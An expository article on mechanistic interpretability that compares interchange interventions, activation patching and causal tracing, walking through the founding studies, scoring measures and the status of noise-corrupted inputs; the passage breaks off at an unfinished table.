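# Interchange interventions, activation patching and causal tracing: one operation or three?

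## How an activation is copied from one run of a network to another

Interchange interventions, activation patching and causal tracing are experimental procedures in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. In each procedure, an experimenter runs a network, overwrites an internal value partway through, and observes the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the three names as alternatives for a single technique. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts interchange interventions in one class and the other two in another, on the grounds that researchers use them to answer different scientific questions. However, researchers using methods from different classes can run identical code, so whether their methods are the same depends on what the name of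 a method is meant to refer to.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training. A forward pass is one run of these operations from input to output, and an activation is any value the network computes along the way. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for patching experiments. Each token becomes a vector, its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. The running state at one token position is called the residual stream, and layers affect one another only through it. The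 term and the view behind it owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

What does a layer add? Its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between positions. A head computes a weight for every position up to its own, mixes the vectors at those positions accordingly, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at its own position. It cannot draw on later positions. After the heads comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some authors call a feed-forward network. It handles one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers just after the non-linear step are the neurons.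 Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write $x_i^l$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, so that

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

At the end an unembedding matrix turns the final state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities for the next token. Because the final state is a sum, the logits are a sum as well: one contribution from each head, one from each MLP, and one from the embedding. (Layer normalization, a rescaling step before each block, complicates the addition, though it becomes a linear operation plus a constant if one holds its scale fixed.)

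The logit difference, the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another, is popular largely because of this additive structure. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", so a component that raises the scores of all names equally has no effect on it. A component that adds 1 to the difference does so regardless of the other components. Probabilities are not additive in this way, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the common measures, but they warn that it can rise because the wrong answer's score falls, not only because the right answer's score rises. An intervention that only damages the network can therefore look like one that restores an answer, so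 they recommend checking the two scores separately.

### The network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable, a function that determines its value from the values of the others. A neural network fits this definition. In Asiaee's minimal example, a network with two hidden layers, the input determines the first layer's activations, these determine the second layer's, and those determine the output. The input comes from outside, the two sets of activations and the output are the variables inside, and the functions that compute each stage from the one before are the mechanisms. The network has no randomness, so the same input and intervention always give the same result.

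Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. The other mechanisms stay the same, so only the variables that depend on it can change. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) has a worked example with a tiny network that gives "true" for a positive output and "false" otherwise. On the input (0, 1), its two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, or "false". Fixing the first hidden value at 1.34 and running the rest of the network as usual changes the output to 0.48, or "true". The hidden value and the output both rise by 1.68, as expected if the hidden value feeds into the output with a weight of 1.

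*The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph, but states that this does not imply that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the causal view to give a meaning to interventions on a deterministic computation, and makes no claim about causes in the world outside. In this limited sense, the causal view is hard to dispute. Someone who studies an economy or a brain can neither measure nor set most of its variables, but in a network, as Geiger and colleagues stress, researchers can do both exactly. In a sense, they already know every low-level causal fact about the network. They lack a description short enough to understand, and disputes over patching experiments are mostly about which descriptions the results support.

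### One replacement, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which activations carry the landmark's identity through to the answer, one picks a second prompt that names a different landmark but is otherwise as similar as possible, such as "The Louvre is in", for which the answer is "Paris". One also picks a site in the network, such as the output of the MLP in a certain layer at the last token of the landmark's name.

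The experimenter first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the vector at that site. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and, when the computation reaches the same site, replaces the new vector with the saved one. The rest of the pass uses the ordinary weights. The experimenter then compares the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an unaltered run on the Colosseum prompt, which makes three forward passes in all. In practice, researchers repeat this for every layer, and often for every position.

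In the altered run all earlier layers, and all positions before the site, hold exactly what they would have held anyway. At the site itself one term of the sum in the residual stream has changed. The model predicts the next word from the last position of the prompt, however, and the landmark's name stands earlier, so the change can reach the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry it across. Adapting the notation of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), one can write the whole operation in a line. If $b$ is the Colosseum prompt, $s$ the Louvre prompt, $h$ the chosen site and $h(s)$ its value in the Louvre run, the altered output is

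$$f\big(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)\big).$$

Because the network is deterministic, nothing changes if $s$ and $b$ are the same prompt. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and $h$ is the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, then all later layers receive the same input as in the Louvre run, so the output is exactly the Louvre output. We learn nothing about the model from either case, though both are decent checks on one's code. The informative choices of $h$ are smaller, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of a single head or MLP, or a single neuron. Replacing a residual-stream state swaps in everything the model has accumulated at that position, while replacing an MLP output changes only one contribution to it.

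The choice of $s$ matters as much, because the experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. If $s$ is "The Louvre is in", the experiment tracks information about the landmark. If $s$ is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", it tracks the language of the prompt. If both prompts named the Colosseum, but one asked for its city and the other for its country, it would track the requested attribute. This selectivity is the main difference from setting an activation to zero, which disturbs everything the activation carries at once.

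Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum, that each stop just before the name of a city. They copied the residual-stream state at layer 20 from the token "Tower" onto "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they applied the unembedding matrix directly to the copied vector, a technique known as the logit lens, "France" came first and "Paris" third. Reading an activation and moving it are different experiments and can give different results. The swap shows that this state was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not that the information is present only there or that the same site would matter for another landmark.

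The interchange-intervention literature calls the two inputs the base and the source. The experimenter alters the run on the base input, here the Colosseum prompt, using a value from the run on the source input, here the Louvre prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base the "destination", and Lincroft and colleagues call it the "target". Asiaee's terms are easy to misread because, in the paper's example of an interchange intervention, "source" means the base input and a "donor" supplies the value.

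### Operation, quantity and claim

The formula above describes an operation: which value goes where, in which run. It does not say what to measure afterwards. Suppose that the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is −4 on the base input and +5 on the source input, and that a patch brings the base run up to −0.5. One common summary is the recovery score, the share of the gap that the patch closes. Asiaee writes it for a "clean" prompt that shows some behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not, which here are the source and the base:

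$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}},$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The invented numbers give 3.5 / 9, or about 39%. Someone who instead counts how often the top answer changes would record a zero, because "Rome" is still ahead. Had the patch reached +0.5, the recovery score would have gone up only to 50%, while the count would have jumped from failure to success.

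*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swaps activations, layer by layer and in both directions, between two contexts that contain the same ambiguous word. It reports two measures for the same swaps. Token overlap is the proportion of the ten most likely next tokens that match those of the source context. "Swap effectiveness" is a ratio of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper's formula divides the altered output's divergence from the base's original output by its divergence from the source's original output. The accompanying text instead describes the denominator as the divergence between the two unaltered contexts. As a swap approaches complete success, the ratio in the formula grows without limit, while the ratio in the text approaches 1 if the divergences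 are taken in the same order. The swap is clearly described, but readers can't tell from that description what a swap effectiveness of 3 means.

A score alone doesn't show which swaps it summarizes. Asiaee treats every such score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. One example is a test that swaps each part of a candidate explanation with probability $p$. Setting $p = 0.1$ tests whether the explanation holds under mild disturbance. Setting $p = 0.5$ makes the test much more demanding, although the code and the scoring formula stay the same.

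The remaining difference is in what the researcher claims. Two researchers could run the Louvre-to-Colosseum swap at the same site in the same model. The first is searching for components that matter, sees the logit difference move towards "Paris", and reports that this MLP contributes to the recall of locations. The second has written down a small algorithm beforehand (look up the landmark's city, then print it), claimed that the site holds the city, and predicted the answer "Paris". If the altered run produces "Paris", the result supports both claims. If it produces "Lyon", the second researcher's prediction has failed, but the first can still report an effect, because the score for "Rome" has collapsed and the logit difference may well have risen.

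Asiaee puts the claim that a simpler model behaves like the network under matching interventions in one class and the claim that some component supports a behaviour in another, even though both rest on sampling inputs, intervening and averaging a score. Heimersheim and Nanda group procedures by the act of replacing activations, so their list includes many names. Geiger and colleagues, whose theory is about high-level models, propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, so the division is not between researchers who test such models and those who do not. These differences need only be about vocabulary, but a reader who infers the claim from the name may mistake a high recovery score for evidence that the network looks up a city.

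## The three procedures as their authors defined them

The notation $f(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s))$ is enough to state all three procedures. The founding studies differ in their choice of $b$ and $s$, their measurements after the intervention, and their conclusions. Each began with a fairly specific question about a network: whether it applies the logic of negation, where its gender bias arises, how it picks the right one of two names, or where it stores facts.

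### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* to find out whether BERT had learned how negation affects entailment. BERT is a transformer whose attention heads, unlike those described above, can also draw on later positions. The task was natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second. The researchers wrote 2,678 examples in which the two sentences differ by one word, and one word is more general than the other, as "plants" is more general than "flowers". If the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the entailment, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

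A short algorithm gets every example right. It works out the relation between the two words, stores it in a variable called *lexrel*, and returns it, reversed if the sentences contain "not". To find out whether BERT has a counterpart of this variable, the researchers examined 36 vectors, the states at 12 layers above each of three tokens (the two words that differ and a marker at the start of the input). They first trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from an activation. The probes could recover *lexrel* at 34 of the 36 sites, which hardly narrows the search. A probe can also succeed by using information that doesn't affect the network's output.

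The interchange intervention tests for that influence. Let $a$ be the algorithm, $v$ its variable, and $b$ and $s$ two examples. The researchers first work out what the algorithm would answer on $b$ if $v$ had the value it takes on $s$. If the word relation is the same in both examples, the answer stays as it was, and if it differs, the answer flips. This predicted answer is the counterfactual label. They then make the corresponding replacement in BERT at a site $h$ and check whether

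$$f\big(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = a\big(b;\; v \leftarrow v(s)\big).$$

After trial swaps at all 36 sites, they chose the third layer above the changed word in the second sentence and ran a swap there for every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples within which the equation holds for every pair. The four largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In each group, many of the swaps changed BERT's answer. This matters because a site with no influence would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

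Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of entailment and negation. The evidence would not support a much bolder claim. The 98 examples make up less than 4% of the dataset, and the researchers picked them out after seeing the results. They calculated that, if swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$. But that baseline is easy to beat, since BERT presumably represents similar words with similar vectors whatever it goes on to compute. The group of 98 covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. Geiger and colleagues see a coherent region of meaning in this, but it is also consistent with similarity between words explaining part of the result.

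The 2020 paper describes its method as not yet formally grounded. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) supplied a theory and a three-stage procedure. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, searches for an alignment (a correspondence between the causal model's variables and parts of the network), and tests each candidate alignment with interchange interventions.

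Their example is a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds their sum at a site $h$, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6). If $h$ holds the sum of the first two digits, copying its value from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The output would instead be 9 if $h$ held only the first digit, 15 if it held the finished total, and 6 if it held nothing that affects the output.

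One such result is weak evidence, so the test covers every pair of inputs, a million pairs for three-digit inputs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a matching test succeeds for the site that holds the third digit, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This means that each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and intervening on the variable corresponds to intervening on the group.

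Geiger and colleagues returned to language inference, this time with sentences full of quantifiers ("every baker eats no bread"). BERT reached 88% accuracy on unseen examples, while a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 46%. Because a tree-structured logical procedure had produced the correct answers in the dataset, simplified versions of it were obvious hypotheses about what a successful network might compute. The researchers replaced internal vectors in both networks and compared the outputs with what these versions predicted. They concluded that BERT partially realizes the procedure's causal structure and that the BiLSTM does not. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) scores such tests by the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output, which it reports as interchange intervention accuracy.

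In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give a more general definition with any number of source inputs $s_1, \dots, s_k$, each paired with its own set of internal variables. The sets may not overlap, so no variable receives two values. One runs the model on each source input separately, records the values of the variables paired with it, and then runs the model on the base input with all of them fixed at once:

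$$f\big(b;\; h_1 \leftarrow h_1(s_1),\; \dots,\; h_k \leftarrow h_k(s_k)\big).$$

In the addition network, one could take the sum of the first two digits from (4, 5, 6) and the third digit from (7, 8, 9). The hypothesis would then predict 18 for any base input. With several sources, one can test whether two parts of an explanation also hold jointly, but the number of tests grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand, with 81 possible inputs, to match an algorithm with two intermediate variables. Replacing both variables from separate sources already allows 81³, or 531,441, combinations of base and source inputs.

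This definition and the one from 2020 both describe an operation on a single causal model, which may be a network or an algorithm. Neither mentions a high-level model. The test consists of performing the operation on both the network and the algorithm and comparing the results.

### Activation patching

Activation patching has no founding paper in the same sense. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) cites *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) as the source of the technique, although the earlier paper took its own terms from the statistics of medical trials. For example, a drug may cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease being treated. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin, the mediator, and a direct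 effect by every other route. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" makes these 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. It is this large because the probability of "he" rises about tenfold and that of "she" falls about ninefold, and the ratio multiplies the two changes.

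To measure the indirect effect, the researchers run the nurse prompt but set a chosen neuron, at the position of the profession, to its value on the man prompt. If $b$ is the nurse prompt and $s$ the man prompt, this is again $f(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s))$. To measure the direct effect, they run the man prompt but hold the neuron at its value on the nurse prompt, which is $f(s;\; h \leftarrow h(b))$. They average the effects over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions.

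In a second experiment, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences in which "she" could refer to either of two people, and replaced the attention weights of heads instead of neuron activations. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all 144. They concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network carries most of it. The comparison with all 144 heads somewhat overstates the sparsity, since many of the other heads reduce the effect. But a copy of the model with random weights did not show the same concentration, so the pattern comes from training, not the architecture.

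Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used replacements to work out how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in prompts like the earlier one about John, Mary and the store. On average, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name. In the main experiments, they took an attention head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. They used a refinement called path patching, which confines the change to chosen routes through the network. They considered a head important if replacing its output greatly reduced the logit difference.

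In other experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether two classes of heads active at the second "John" pass on the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. They replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from sentences in which the position was different. The logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the later heads that receive the signal. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as far. So these heads pass on the position and hardly anything about the name. Wang and colleagues learned this about what the heads compute by choosing the source inputs carefully, using the same measure as before.

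Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, as the circuit, meaning the part of the network that they hold responsible for the behaviour. They claim that it implements a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with random names, 87% of the logit difference remained. This kind of replacement is called an ablation, and it removes the information an activation carries without putting other specific information in its place. The circuit did less well on their most demanding test, in which a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full network up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original difference.

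By 2024 the practice was common enough for Heimersheim and Nanda to set it out in six steps, the same ones followed in the Colosseum and Louvre example. The sixth step, repeating the patch for every activation of interest, turns the procedure into a search, and they advise starting with whole residual-stream states and moving to finer parts later. None of the steps involves predicting the result, and they say only that the altered output typically lies between the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

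They also give names to the two directions in which one can copy. Let $c$ be a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and $\tilde c$ a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising copies from the clean run into the corrupted one, and noising copies from the corrupted run into the clean one:

$$\text{denoising: } f\big(\tilde c;\; h \leftarrow h(c)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{noising: } f\big(c;\; h \leftarrow h(\tilde c)\big).$$

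Researchers use denoising to find patches that restore the behaviour and noising to find patches that break it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different answers about the same component, because denoising tests what is sufficient for the behaviour and noising tests what is necessary. The experiments by Wang and colleagues described above use noising. The terms refer only to the direction of copying, so causal tracing is a form of denoising even though it involves adding random noise. Neither term fits an interchange intervention very well, because both of its inputs are ordinary examples and neither counts as damaged.

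The recovery score introduced earlier (patched minus corrupted, divided by clean minus corrupted) suits a denoising experiment. The numerator is the indirect effect of changing the prompt from corrupted to clean, expressed as a difference rather than the ratio Vig and colleagues use, and the denominator is the total effect. Zhang and Nanda take this normalization from Wang and colleagues. In a noising experiment, the same formula gives 1 when the patch does nothing and 0 when it destroys the behaviour completely, so interpreting the score requires knowing the direction of the patch.

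A patch's score also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In the task with the two names, one can replace the names in a sentence with three random names. Neither original name then appears, so their logit difference should be close to 0 on average. One can instead change which of the two names is repeated, as Zhang and Nanda do. This gives a normal example with the opposite answer, so the logit difference should be about −3.56. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1.78 therefore scores 50% with the first kind of corruption and 25% with the second.

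### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find out where a language model stores facts. The method takes three runs of the model on a prompt that mentions a subject and stops just before one of its properties, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save all its internal states. In the corrupted run, they add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here those of "The Space Needle", before the first layer. They set the noise level at three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer. In the corrupted-with-restoration run, the model again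 starts from the noisy embeddings, but at one layer and one token position the researchers put the clean state back. Everything after that point follows from the ordinary weights. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the altered run is

$$f\big(c + \varepsilon;\; h \leftarrow h(c)\big).$$

The base and the source are therefore the same sentence. The method needs no second prompt, which makes it easy to apply to many facts. However, the corrupted input is not a text that anyone could type, and it has no correct answer of its own. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. The total effect is this probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run, and the indirect effect of a state is how much restoring that state raises the probability above its corrupted-run value.

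They applied this to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had a strong effect in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the average effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15. At that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points when they restored only the MLP contributions and at 1.6 points when they restored only the attention contributions, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

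Dividing these averages by the total effect puts them roughly on the scale of the recovery score: about 47% for the single state, 35% for the MLPs and 9% for attention. The patches differ in size, though. According to Zhang and Nanda, Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together, so the 35% is not the share of any one MLP.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether these effects depended on the MLPs. They restored a clean state but held the later MLPs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce a similar result. From these results, they hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of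 the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP to see whether they could insert a new fact.

The use of noise matters more than the original study suggests. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, once with noise and once with the original subject replaced by another of the same kind ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"). They found the clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with the replaced subject. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. They still don't dismiss the results from noise, partly because for some arithmetic tasks in another model the concentration was stronger with replaced tokens. In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers no longer used the noise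 method much, partly because the model may still answer correctly with slightly less noise. The figures of Meng and colleagues are best taken as the historical result that made the method known, and the location of the peak is more secure than its height.

The table sets the founding studies side by side, together with the denoising procedure in the form that Zhang and Nanda give it.

| Procedure and study | Origin of the replacement value | Input of the altered run | Quantity reported | Claim made |
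|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention, Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Run on another example | An ordinary example | Size of the groups in which every swap gives the predicted answer | BERT partially implements an algorithm for entailment under negation |
| Interchange intervention, Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Run on another example | An ordinary example | Agreement with the output that the high-level model predicts | BERT partially realizes a tree-structured logical procedure; the BiLSTM does not |
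| Causal mediation analysis, Vig and colleagues | Run on the edited prompt ("man" for "nurse") | The original prompt | Relative change in the ratio of two answers' probabilities | A small part of the network carries most of the gender bias |
| Patching of attention heads, Wang and colleagues | Run on a sentence with other names or positions | The intact sentence | Drop in the logit difference | A circuit of 26 heads carries out a three-step algorithm |
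| Activation patching (denoising), Zhang and Nanda | Run on the clean prompt | The corrupted prompt | Recovery score | The patched component matters for the behaviour |
| Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues | Clean run on the same prompt | The same prompt with noise on the subject's embeddings | Rise in the probability of the correct answer | Middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token |

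## Whether the three are the same operation

The founding studies measured different quantities and drew different conclusions, but they may still have done the same thing to the network. Many researchers take this for granted. Zhang and Nanda introduce activation patching as "also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same three names to a single procedure, in which the corrupted run may use either another prompt or noise on the embeddings. The reasoning behind this view has three premises:

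1. Each procedure sets an internal variable of the network to a fixed value during a run.
2. That value is the one the variable takes when the network runs on another input.
3. Setting an internal variable, during the run on a base input, to the value it takes on a source input is an interchange intervention.

A procedure is an interchange intervention if all three premises hold for it. They hold for patching between two ordinary prompts, such as those about the Colosseum and the Louvre. Zero and mean ablation usually violate the second premise. Whether causal tracing with noise qualifies depends on what counts as an input.

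The third premise is just the definition. Geiger and colleagues put no condition on how the base relates to the source, so it makes no difference whether an experimenter calls one clean and the other corrupted.

The "variable" in the first premise can be a group of neurons or several layers at once, so the premise covers more than it may seem to. Meng and colleagues restored neighbouring MLPs together, which is one interchange intervention with several targets, but it is a different experiment from restoring the same MLPs one at a time. Using noise in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers jointly gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the separate effects. Path patching and replacement within a subspace fall outside the simple definition, because path patching changes a value for only some of the components that receive it, and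 subspace replacement changes only part of the value. Geiger and colleagues have broader definitions for both.

### Ablation and the second premise

Zero and mean ablation fail the second premise, because usually no input makes a head's output exactly zero or exactly equal to its average over many inputs. Resample ablation satisfies it, because the new value comes from a run on another input. "Ablation" therefore describes the experimenter's aim of removing information, and only some ablations are interchange interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda count zero and mean ablation as patching techniques, which is reasonable in the wide sense of "patching", but that sense includes operations that aren't interchange interventions.

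Zero can also be a value that neurons take on ordinary inputs. The hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Four of its neurons encode the difference between the shapes in the first pair, and all four are zero when those shapes are equal. Setting them to zero is therefore an interchange intervention whose source is any input with an equal first pair. An experimenter who did this to delete the information about the first pair would instead set it to "equal".

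How much depends on the second premise? Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, answers this exactly for an idealized network. Several components, the "carriers", each add a fixed direction to the residual stream. The size of carrier $i$'s contribution on input $x$ is a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$, and the network chooses between two answers by the sign of a score $s$. One unit of carrier $i$ changes the score by $\beta_i$. Let $x_B$ be the base input, which Khemais calls the receiver, and $x_A$ the source input, or donor. Patching or ablating carrier $i$ then changes the score by

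$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much its coefficient differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its coefficient in the receiver. Neither effect limits the size of the other. If the coefficient is 5 on both inputs, patching the carrier does nothing, but ablating it may change the answer.

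Khemais also constructs the opposite case. Suppose two carriers each have $\beta_i = 1$ and a coefficient of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the receiver's score is −1. Patching either carrier adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either one adds only 0.5, so the score is still negative and the answer doesn't change. A researcher who only patches will therefore correctly report that either carrier is sufficient to change the answer, while one who only ablates will correctly report that neither is necessary for the original answer.

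In this model, replacing the coefficient with any number $a$ changes the score by $\beta_i(a - \alpha_i(x_B))$, so patching, zero ablation and mean ablation differ only in the choice of $a$. In a sense, this supports treating them all as one operation, activation replacement. But where $a$ comes from determines what the result is about, and the second premise is a claim about where $a$ comes from.

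The theorem concerns ablation by editing weights, which affects every run of the network, not just one. This difference doesn't matter for a single component, because Khemais proves that projecting a direction out of the component's output weights gives every later part of the network the same values as making the matching change to its activation. The idealized model differs more seriously from real transformers, where ablating a head also changes what the MLP in the same layer computes. Khemais measured this interaction across 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task, and the idealized model tended to predict the network's behaviour less well where the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The formulas are therefore a poor guide to effect sizes in GPT-2, but one example is enough to prove that patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same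 component.

### The status of noised inputs

Causal tracing with noise satisfies the second premise, because the restored state comes from an ordinary run on "The Space Needle is in downtown". The difficulty is with the base, because no text produces its noised embeddings.

If we take the network's input to be the text, then the embeddings are internal variables, and adding noise to them is itself an intervention that sets them to values no input produces. Causal tracing then combines two interventions, and only the restoration is an interchange intervention.

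Alternatively, one can treat the embeddings as the input. A noised embedding is then another possible input, and causal tracing fits the definition with $b = c + \varepsilon$ and $s = c$. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows this because an input can be any value of the input variables, and those values are real numbers in their hand-built network.

Their own paper lists Meng and colleagues both among the studies that use mediation analysis, beside Vig and colleagues, and among those that use ablation, where it describes causal tracing as "adding random noise to the activations". Ablation fits the first half of the procedure, in which noise removes information about the subject, and mediation analysis fits the second, in which restoration copies some of that information back.

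The choice of reading matters more when a high-level model has to predict the result. Geiger and colleagues explain how to build the alignment this requires. The researcher first states which inputs of the network correspond to which inputs of the algorithm. In the hand-built network, two input neurons encode each shape. Three vectors stand for the triangle, the square and the pentagon, and the map is undefined for every other vector. The researcher then runs the network on each of these inputs, records the value at the chosen internal site, and maps it to the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the corresponding input. The map is undefined for any internal value that none of these inputs produces.

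One can infer from the definition, though Geiger and colleagues do not, that the noised run in causal tracing has no counterpart in the high-level model. If one adds noise to the vector for a triangle, the result stands for no shape, so the algorithm has no input and produces no counterfactual label to compare with the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over interventions that have a counterpart in the high-level model, so the noised run would count neither as a success nor as a failure. Similarly, the noised vectors for the Space Needle stand for no landmark, so an algorithm that looks up the landmark's city and prints it has nothing to look up.

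Zero ablation usually lacks a label too, but for a different reason. The base is an ordinary input, but no input produces the inserted value. When Meng and colleagues held later MLPs to their corrupted values, the base and some of the inserted values both came from noise.

The algorithm predicts "Seattle" for the restored run only if the map is extended. This is a sensible reading, since the restored state is supposed to contain the city and the algorithm only has to print it. For example, every noised embedding could stand for an "unknown landmark", whose city the algorithm cannot look up. Restoring the site would then set the city variable to Seattle, and the run would have a label. But the extension is an additional hypothesis about the network, and it could be false. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the success of noise corruption as "highly sensitive to the noise level", and if weak noise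 leaves the landmark identifiable, the noised embeddings do not stand for an unknown landmark. The researcher would have to specify how much noise makes a landmark unknown, and test that separately.

There is also a simple way to give noised runs a high-level value. When Geiger and colleagues express ablation in terms of high-level models, they use a two-valued variable that records whether the component has been altered. A noised run has the value "altered" in such a model. But the model has no variable for the city, so it can't predict which city the network will name after a restoration.

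### Whether noise changes which components researchers find

If noise only removed information about the subject, replacing the subject with another should identify much the same components. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found the same region but with a much lower peak, as described above. Their comparison on attention heads is more informative, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences like the one about John, Mary and the store.

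Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by putting the other name in its place. They then restored the output of one head at a time, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With the probability of the correct name as the measure, they detected these heads:

| Class of head | Role in the circuit | Detected with a replaced name | Detected with noise |
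|---|---|---|---|
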